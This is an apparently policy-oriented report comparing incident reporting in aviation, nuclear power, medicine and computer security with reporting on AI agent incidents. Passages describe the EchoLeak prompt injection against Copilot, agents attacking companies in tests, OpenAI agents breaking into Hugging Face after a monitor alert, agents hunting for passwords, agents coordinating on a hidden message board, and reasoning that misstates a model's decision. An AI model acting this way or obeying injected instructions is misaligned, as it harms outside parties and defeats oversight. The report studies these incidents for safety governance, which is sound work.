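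The mix of sources in Kumar's registry makes fully autonomous systems look much more harmful than assistants. Among its 336 records of generative AI agents that took an action, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Most of the records on assistants come from researchers who found a weakness before anybody exploited it, whereas more than half of those on fully autonomous systems describe real attacks or failures. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, nearly all of the difference disappeared, and the figures became 42% and 45%. One researcher's website also supplied 75 of the 336 records. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, decline to estimate failure rates from the registry.

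### What a record of an agent incident needs

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk, because somebody still has to work out what caused them. It cites an attempt to have language models infer possible causes from incident reports. A model can suggest that an agent had too much access, but it cannot check this if the report leaves out what access the agent had.

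*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works from the possible causes of an incident to the evidence that would confirm each one. Its approach draws on aviation investigations, which trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to the organisation behind it. System factors, such as the agent's training or faulty scaffolding, are present before it starts work. Contextual factors belong to the particular job and include an ambiguous request, excessive access to tools or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors come last: the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan incorrectly. The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

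To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** contain everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding, with times. They include the instructions, the pages the agent read, its written reasoning and the commands it issued.
- **System details** include the exact version of the model, its settings, and a history of recent changes to its training or software.
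- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after.

The logs could show whether an attack caused the shop's $400 payment, and information about the agent's tools would show how it got the company card. System details would show whether the trouble began with last week's update. If it did, the supplier's other customers should hear about it.

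Ezell and colleagues test their scheme on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Public documents describe the attack but don't explain why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instruction from the user's, or it may have recognised the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first fault but not the second. Without the logs and the written reasoning, nobody outside Microsoft can tell which fault occurred or judge whether the company's repair was adequate.

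The registry later compiled by Kumar and colleagues shows that public sources often lack this information. The field for the tools an agent could use is "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 of them the sources do not describe how any safeguard performed. More careful editing would not fill these gaps, because only the companies have the information.

Because much of the information is private, Ezell and colleagues would put only some of it in the report: the versions, a description of the tools and edited extracts from the logs. The developer and the business running the agent would keep the complete logs, under whatever data preservation rules apply, because investigators may need them to run the incident again. Anthropic could correct its account of the Mythos 5 case only because it had the full transcript to replay. That case also supports the paper's warning that a model's written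 reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision, since a record of the reasoning alone would have preserved the wrong explanation.

When a business runs an agent on an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer gets no such evidence, so Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend to everyone in the supply chain. They also want a common standard for incident records, since none exists, and cheaper ways to report. Saving complete logs and recording the state of every tool could cost a small shop more than the $400.

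Little of this is under way in government. In November NIST listed evidence collection and information sharing among its areas for future work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, suggests a compulsory federal database, an anonymous channel for engineers and a register of AI systems set up before any incident occurs. If the register recorded how many tasks each system performs, it could supply the measure of use that the present databases lack.

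## How did aviation and nuclear power learn to report near misses?

In 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington that another crew had narrowly missed six weeks before. In 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania overheated after a fault that another plant had survived 18 months earlier. Both times somebody had written a warning, but it had not reached the crews who needed it. American aviation and nuclear power built most of their present reporting systems in response to these accidents.

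### The hill near Dulles and the valve at Davis-Besse

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying toward Dulles airport in cloud when a controller cleared it for the approach from 44 miles out. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet, but the minimum for that stretch was 3,400. The aircraft struck Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators mainly faulted the crew's decision to descend. According to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they also faulted the FAA, which had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms.

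The United Airlines crew that narrowly missed the hill had misread the same approach at night and discovered the mistake only after landing. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper, recounts that they reported it to United's new internal programme, which warned every United pilot. TWA's pilots never saw the warning, because the airlines had no way to pass such warnings to one another.

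The nuclear warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 a relief valve there opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open and let coolant escape. A misleading gauge reading made the system appear to be filling up, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they found the open valve and shut a second valve behind it. *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a record kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts the time at about 25 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the consequences were not serious.

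On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for over two hours and the core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It estimated that the accident cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, titled his own account *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

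Three people had seen the danger in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse fault would quite possibly have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent an analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the companies that ran the reactors.

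United's warning stayed inside the company because there was no channel for sharing it more widely, whereas the Davis-Besse warning reached the regulator, which did not pass it on. Nuclear plants were already sending the NRC event reports, and a letter from the NRC (1980) mentions a review of those from 1976 to 1978. Requiring plants to report had not been enough, because nobody was responsible for identifying which reports mattered to other plants and telling them.

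### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. That August it arranged for NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish anyone, to run the programme instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still helps pay for it.

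Anyone can file a report, on paper or online. Each form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard such as a faulty navigation aid, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
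3. They combine reports of the same event and choose which ones need full analysis. They may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. They return the strip to the reporter, stamped with the date, and keep no copy.
5. They remove anything else that could identify people, add the report to a public database and destroy the original.

Once NASA returns the strip, it cannot ask the reporter any more questions. The system gives up some later evidence to gain reporters' trust, and the FAA's 2021 guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Most reports do not go through every step, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20% enter the database.

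The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to take action against the person who filed it. People who file reports can also avoid penalties for violations the FAA discovers in other ways. Suppose a controller tells the FAA that a pilot climbed past the assigned altitude. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years, and the event must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Pilots therefore have a good reason to report a mistake at once, before they know whether anyone noticed.

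Both protections cover near misses and small errors, but not crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), without removing the names.

The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026). February 2026 was slower, with 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. Only 266 came from air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme with the FAA.

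Those 2.3 million reports have led to about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Of the first 130 it sent, 108 drew a response, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

The reports are a poor basis for statistics. In a separate note on the data, the FAA warns that some people file mainly to protect themselves, and that flight recorders show even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The number of reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop does not show whether individual flights became safer.

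Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which the FAA offers pilots limited immunity for reporting to their employer. These can lead to quicker and cheaper fixes within the airline, but NASA's paper on confidential reporting warns that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Most of these programmes now also send their reports to NASA, which fixes the problem that kept United's warning from reaching TWA.

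### How the NTSB investigates

When an aircraft does crash, the NTSB investigates. Congress created the board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the board was separated because the department regulates transport, so an accident may reveal the department's own failings. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the board found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. It attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its workers, but also faulted the regulator, listing the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing cause.

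The NTSB first decides whether to send a team to the site. Investigators then collect wreckage, recordings, maintenance records and interviews, and specialists work out the sequence of events. The board, or a senior official in smaller cases, adopts a report that states the probable cause. *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB's description of its work, gives a target of 12 to 24 months. The agency completed 1,357 aviation reports in 2025, the great majority on small accidents.

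The NTSB has only about 400 employees, who cannot know every engine and control system, so it borrows experts from the companies involved. Under its party system, the board invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join the fact-finding, and the FAA takes part by law. *The Party System*, another NTSB page, explains that these experts report to the NTSB and that companies may not send lawyers. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and can propose their own conclusions, which go on the public record, but they take no part in the analysis.

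A manufacturer that helps to examine its own engine has an interest in the result. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the board, found that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite "inherent conflicts of interest". Victims' families also complain that their lawyers cannot join the team. The Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* notes that courts have upheld this exclusion even when claimants objected that taking an engine apart would spoil the evidence.

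Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation*, the board's investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". This makes it easier for engineers and pilots to speak freely, and for companies to lend their best people, than if an investigation could end in a judgment against them.

The U.S. Code supports this by barring the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a recent case in which a federal court in Washington state struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's opinion that relied on it. Courts may admit the investigators' factual reports, however, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* confirms. In a lawsuit over the Alaska Airlines panel, a passenger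 could use the investigators' factual finding that the bolts were missing, but not the board's opinion that Boeing's poor oversight was the cause. Companies therefore get much less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA, because they can still be sued and the investigation may supply most of the plaintiff's facts.

The NTSB cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations, but it reports that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed.

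### What nuclear power changed after Three Mile Island

Unlike reports to NASA's scheme, nuclear plants' reports are compulsory, signed and public. Under rules in force since 1984, a plant must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours of a serious event, depending on its type, and send a written Licensee Event Report within 60 days. The report gives the cause, the possible consequences, the repairs and any similar earlier event at that plant. NRC inspectors work at every site, so an operator that fails to report an event runs a real risk of being caught.

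Under these rules, a plant must report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The Davis-Besse valve would be reportable today, as it was in 1977. California's AI law, by contrast, mostly applies after a death, an injury or enormous damage.

For the more worrying near misses, the NRC also estimates the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already failed. If a fault disables one cooling system, and the remaining ones would fail together once in 1,000 such cases, the event scores one in 1,000. The NRC calls anything above one in a million a precursor, and treats one in 1,000 or more as significant. This lets it rank events by how close they came to disaster, even though all ended harmlessly. NIST and its partner agencies have not yet produced such a scale for AI agents.

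Nobody had figures beforehand for how likely the 1977 sequence of events at Davis-Besse was. After Three Mile Island, Representative Morris Udall asked the NRC's advisers how likely that sequence would have seemed before it happened, according to a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980). For Three Mile Island, the presidential commission concluded from a 1974 government study that small leaks of this kind were likely enough that the industry should have expected one after more than 400 reactor-years of operation.

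The plant owners responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. INPO's staff read event reports from all the plants, decide which ones matter elsewhere, and send out the lessons, a job that nobody had in 1977. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies to watch people work at each plant for a week or two. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

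INPO has no legal power, but the mutual company that insures the owners' plants against damage, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers its ratings when it sets premiums. Chief executives also learn one another's ratings at a private meeting each year, which is embarrassing for those at the bottom. They have reason to care about badly run plants elsewhere in the country, because the law requires every reactor owner to contribute to the bill if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

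The ratings and inspection reports are confidential. A public-interest group sued to obtain event analyses that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. Confidentiality probably makes the inspections more candid, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how its peers rate it.

Peer pressure from INPO has also needed the NRC's backing. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chief executive soon left. Even together, the two organisations can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only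 a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the coolant. The hole had been growing for years, and both NRC inspectors and INPO teams had visited the plant during that time.

### How much of the improvement is due to reporting?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, studies accident and incident data, picks out the main risks and agrees on measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. The team is the source of the figure people quote most often for aviation, an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) credits the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". A document from the US road-safety agency (NHTSA, 2016) contains almost the same sentence, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

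It is unclear how much of the 83% fall was due to reporting. The safety team, which is not itself a reporting system, used voluntary reports as one of several sources. *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, found that the team's early efforts concentrated on the causes of past accidents and incidents. The large shared database that now combines reports and flight data from nearly all US airlines began only around 2008, when the fall was complete. Some airlines' own reporting programmes date from the late 1990s and could have contributed more.

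Technology also improved over the same years. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. The FAA says that this device and its successor helped to cut crashes of that type from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The requirement came out of an accident investigation, and the device would have worked without any near-miss reports.

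There is also no comparison group, such as a similar country that flew for ten years without near-miss reporting. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change the trend. NASA itself calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable".

The better evidence comes from single cases in which a report can be traced to its result. Pilots told the voluntary programmes that the ground-warning devices sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that crews were starting to ignore them. Analysts used flight data to find the causes, the safety team agreed on two changes, and false alarms fell. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway and reported it themselves. They could explain that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the hazard was fixed before it confused anybody else. In both cases people learned something from the reports that they would otherwise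 have learned late or never, though neither case proves that reporting saved a life.

The nuclear evidence has similar weaknesses. US reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Sudden automatic shutdowns have become much rarer, and no US reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. But in the same period the NRC tightened its rules, companies retrained their operators and rebuilt control rooms, and stronger firms bought many of the worst plants. Owners also had a commercial motive to keep reactors running.

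The evidence is clearer on what happens when nobody acts on the reports. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the first US airline crash with mass casualties since 2009. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, an NTSB summary, found that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. After one encounter, when an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, local controllers formed a working group. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts that the group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route and that the FAA did neither, though it closed the route after the crash.

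Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), listed the lack of "proactive data sharing and analysis" among the safety issues. The army had no programme for monitoring the flight data of its helicopters around major airports, and it took little part in reporting systems. Fifty years after TWA 514, aviation had an excellent way of collecting warnings, but the warning before the DCA collision failed at the same point as the one from Davis-Besse.

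### What AI shares with the two industries

AI developers have the problem that led to both systems. In tests run by the same outside firm, models from Anthropic and Google attacked real companies after the same kind of mix-up over a web address. A notice to other developers after the first case might have prevented some of the rest, much as United's warning might have saved the TWA flight. AI products also share parts, as the Babcock & Wilcox reactors did. Thousands of businesses run agents on the same few models, so a fault that one of them finds is likely to matter to many others.

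AI developers are better placed to reconstruct incidents than either industry was, because they can keep an agent's full transcript and replay it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Aviation investigators cannot rerun a flight that crashed, and the best record of the Three Mile Island accident came from a device that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily and forgotten to remove.

NASA's system also depends on a person knowing that something went wrong. In most of the 2026 cases, no person saw the agent act, so there was nobody to file a report. The flight-data programmes, in which airlines scan recordings for trouble the crew may have missed, are probably a closer model. Confidential reports could still help when employees do see something, as the OpenAI team did when it came across the agents' message board in May.

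It would also be harder to offer AI engineers protection in exchange for reports. Pilots file reports because the FAA can suspend their licences and promises not to. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and few of the 2026 incidents clearly broke a law that a regulator could agree not to enforce. Engineers may instead fear being fired or sued by their employer, which the FAA's promise does not cover. Removing names would not hide much either. Airlines make thousands of flights a day, so a report without names could come from almost anyone, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a technical description might be enough to identify the company.

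The utilities that formed INPO in 1979 had little to lose by helping one another, because most were regional monopolies and an accident at any plant threatened them all. AI companies compete for the same customers, and no common insurer charges them more for poor safety. They do share some reputational risk, which may be part of why they endorsed a slower pace so quickly in September. But no US regulator can shut down an AI laboratory as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, and aircraft and reactors also need official approval before they operate.

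AI has no investigator as independent as the NTSB. The NTSB decides what to investigate and which companies may help, whereas OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Several researchers and companies want public bodies modelled on those in aviation. Even so, it would be hard to calculate rates like aviation's accident rates for AI without a count of agents' tasks.

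AI also moves faster, and a model may be out of use before a two-year investigation ends. The NTSB can act sooner, and it issued urgent recommendations on the Reagan National helicopter route 37 days after the collision. Recommendations issued at that pace would still have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out 14 days after its monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026. NASA's analysts read every report within five working days. A similar body would have had time to send a warning if somebody at OpenAI had reported the alert to it.

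## Why has incident reporting worked less well in medicine and computer security?

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, and England's health service now collects nearly as many reports in a day as NASA's system collects in a month. Yet studies of patients' records show that staff do not report most of the harm patients suffer, and hospitals do not investigate every incident they record. Computer security has an excellent shared list of software flaws, but AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them. In 2025, the US government also disbanded its board for investigating major cyber incidents.

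### What hospitals built after "To Err Is Human"

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advises the US government, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended compulsory reporting of deaths and serious harm, and voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser errors. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* traces the idea to aviation and nuclear power.

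The United States never built a single national system. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires hospitals to track harm to patients and analyse its causes, but lets them choose how. Some states require reports of certain events. A 2005 federal law set up a network of patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. A federal agency wrote standard forms for these reports, which cover near misses as well as harm.

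England and Wales opened the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. Reporting was voluntary at first, but since 2010 health organisations have had to report any incident that led to severe harm or death. The database grew to more than 18 million reports, according to *Learning from diagnostic errors to improve patient safety*. England closed it in June 2024 because its computer systems were ageing, and moved to a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* explains that official statistics stopped during the change, and none came out between October 2022 and April 2025.

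### How much harm goes unreported

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), measured what these systems miss by starting from patients' records instead of incident reports. Staff drew a random sample of 780 people from the nearly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers screened their records for signs of trouble, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the 420 cases the reviewers had flagged and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

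The inspector general's office described each event to the hospital involved and asked whether the hospital's reporting systems had a record of it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40, or about 14%. They had reports of two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because the hospitals searched two years after the events and may have been reluctant to hand over sensitive documents. Not all of the missing 86% were mistakes, since the doctors also counted harm that nobody could have prevented.

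Other studies suggest that the finding was not a fluke. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) compared patients' notes with incident reports at a large English hospital. The HHS inspector general's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covered patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the follow-up's detailed figures.

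| Study | Patients | Harm found in their records | Harm the hospitals had captured | Systems counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions to one English hospital, 2004 | 110 admissions | 6 (5%) | Incident reports |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 780 US Medicare patients, October 2008 | 293 events | 40 (14%) | Incident reports |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770 US Medicare patients, October 2018 | 266 events | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear | Incident reports and other surveillance |

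The 35% includes harm that hospitals found by reviewing records or through electronic monitoring of patients, which the 14% mostly left out, so the higher figure does not show that staff report more than they used to. Reviewing records also misses some incidents. Of the 324 incidents of all kinds that Sari and colleagues found, 21 appeared only in the reporting system.

AI developers could test their own records in the same way. An outside auditor would draw a random sample of agents' transcripts, have reviewers look for control incidents, and check how many the company had already recorded. This would estimate the share of incidents that the company records. No AI database has such an estimate. Anthropic's July 2026 review of its own test runs was a step in this direction.

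### Why staff did not report

Hospital managers told the inspector general that 62% of the harmful events in the sample went unreported probably because staff did not think they were reportable. Sometimes nobody had made a visible error, or the harm was a known side effect. Some kinds of harm were so common that staff had become used to them. The managers said they wanted reports of everything, but none of their hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

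Staff reported events much more reliably where their training was specific. They reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A further 25% of the harm was of kinds that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Managers suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

Fear of punishment also discourages reporting. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found lower reporting rates at English hospital trusts that staff saw as punishing those who reported, and higher rates at trusts that kept reports confidential and told staff what came of them. This is only a correlation, but it fits aviation's experience that pilots report more readily when they have protection. Many staff never hear back about their reports. In *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational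 Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, Sujan (2018) recalls hospital workers telling him that their reports had "disappeared into a black hole".

A legal duty to report does not ensure that hospitals do so. Of the 94 harmful events that hospitals had captured in the 2018 sample, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five. The sample is small, but the hospitals already had all 15 events on record.

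OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake with the alert of 27 June 2026, since strange network traffic is easy to take for an expected side effect of a hacking test. The federal guide's phrase "significant uninstructed actions" requires nearly as much interpretation as an instruction to report all harm. A short list of events that staff must always report, such as any outside connection during an offline test, would require less interpretation.

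### Counting reports instead of investigating them

Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's reporting system. At airlines, reports are short and often inaccurate, but they prompt an investigation by a safety team that is independent of the reporter's managers. Managers then have to account for the improvements that follow. Macrae writes that hospitals "collect too much and do too little", putting their effort into forms, categories and charts of how many reports came in.

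Macrae gives the example of patient falls, which made up about a fifth of 1.7 million incidents in the national system. An investigator learns very little from one more report of an ordinary fall. Macrae thinks hospitals could count common falls another way and keep the reporting system for serious or surprising events.

The volume has grown since. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* counts 855,535 records, or about 9,300 a day. In the following quarter, 94.2% of incidents involved little or no physical harm, according to NHS England's *Patient safety event data quarterly publication*. Such reports can still be valuable because they include near misses, but no team could investigate more than a small fraction of them. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) describes local and national systems as overwhelmed, and recommends concentrating on what each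 hospital can learn from its own reports.

American hospitals have a mixed record of following up on reports. In the 2008 sample, they investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed a policy after only five. In the 2018 sample, the inspector general had enough information to judge 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those and made improvements after 11.

Report counts can also be misleading. If staff in the 2008 sample had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the share of harm on record would have risen from 14% to 38%, and the number of reports would have nearly tripled with no change in patients' care.

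Hospitals do sometimes learn from incidents, and Macrae gives some strong examples, including a national alert in 2008 about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply of dialysis units. But the inspector general found that 27% of the Medicare patients in the 2008 sample had suffered harm, and the figure for 2018 was 25%. These numbers make it hard to believe that reporting greatly reduced harm, though there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

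Sujan also proposes that hospitals study how staff prevent harm in difficult conditions, though he concedes there is little rigorous evidence for the approach. England's new service accepts reports of good care, which made up 1.4% of its records in late 2025. An AI record could also include cases where an agent recognised a live system and stopped, as one of Anthropic's models eventually did.

### The Morris worm and the CVE list

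Computer security got its first response centre because of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it onto the early internet on 2 November 1988, and it behaved worse than he expected. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and the copies piled up until machines could do nothing else. A common estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

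Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop the worm, but they had no reliable way to tell everyone else. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which cut off their email. A friend of Morris sent anonymous instructions for blocking the worm, but they arrived too late to help. Later that month the Pentagon's research agency funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. People could report an attack or a flaw to the team at any hour, and it worked with software makers on repairs and published warnings.

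The centre gave people somewhere to report flaws, but companies still had no common names for them. One security product might list three problems where another listed one. In 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list with 321 entries. Someone who finds a flaw asks an authorised organisation, often the software's maker, for an identifier. The organisation reserves one and later publishes it with a description and the affected versions, ideally once a fix is ready.

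For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the number for a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that a vast number of other programs contain. An administrator who reads about the flaw in the news can use the number to find the matching alert in a security scanner and the right patch from each supplier.

CVE lists weaknesses, not incidents, so it does not record who was hacked. A version for AI agents would also be harder to maintain. A typical CVE entry describes a fault in particular code, which a programmer can correct, but an agent's tendency to search for passwords when it gets stuck is not in any one line of code and may appear in only a few runs out of thousands. However, AI developers who host their own models can change a model for all their customers at once, whereas a software patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it.

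### More flaws than people can repair

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed, so if the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too, from somewhat under 700 to about 1,400.

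Repairs have not kept pace with reports of flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded repair. Some of the reports may have been recent, but someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers who do this in their spare time.

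An AI incident record could have the same problem as soon as companies automate the search for incidents. If a scanner wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, people would have to read about 48,000 false alarms. They would then have to investigate each real incident and change the model, its tools or its permissions.

### What breach-notification laws achieve

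A breach-notification law requires an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people concerned. California's was the first in the United States, in force from 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* notes that some laws also require notice to a regulator or to credit agencies, and that the laws differ on how likely harm must be before notice is required.

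According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), these laws are supposed to make companies more careful because a company that must admit to a breach risks losing customers and being sued. In addition, people who know that a thief may have their details can watch their accounts or block new credit in their name.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from each state between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare how complaints changed in states that had just passed a law with how they changed elsewhere. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends. They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

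The effect on all identity theft would be smaller. By the paper's figure, breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so a 6% reduction in thefts caused by breaches would reduce the total by at most about 2%. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, found an average reduction of 2%.

The design probably misses some of the benefit. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in states without such a law, which makes the states look more alike. Notices may also prompt complaints from victims who would otherwise not have known about the theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* concludes that the laws' effectiveness is still "far from settled".

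The modest result is a reason not to expect publicity alone to change AI companies' behaviour much. It is a weaker argument against notifying the victims of an AI agent's break-in, because they need to change their passwords whether or not the notice improves the developer's conduct.

### The unfinished federal rule on cyber incidents

For years the US government relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. Then Russian spies entered federal agencies' networks through SolarWinds software, and criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down. Congress responded in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which required CISA to write a rule for organisations that run essential services. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believed it had happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

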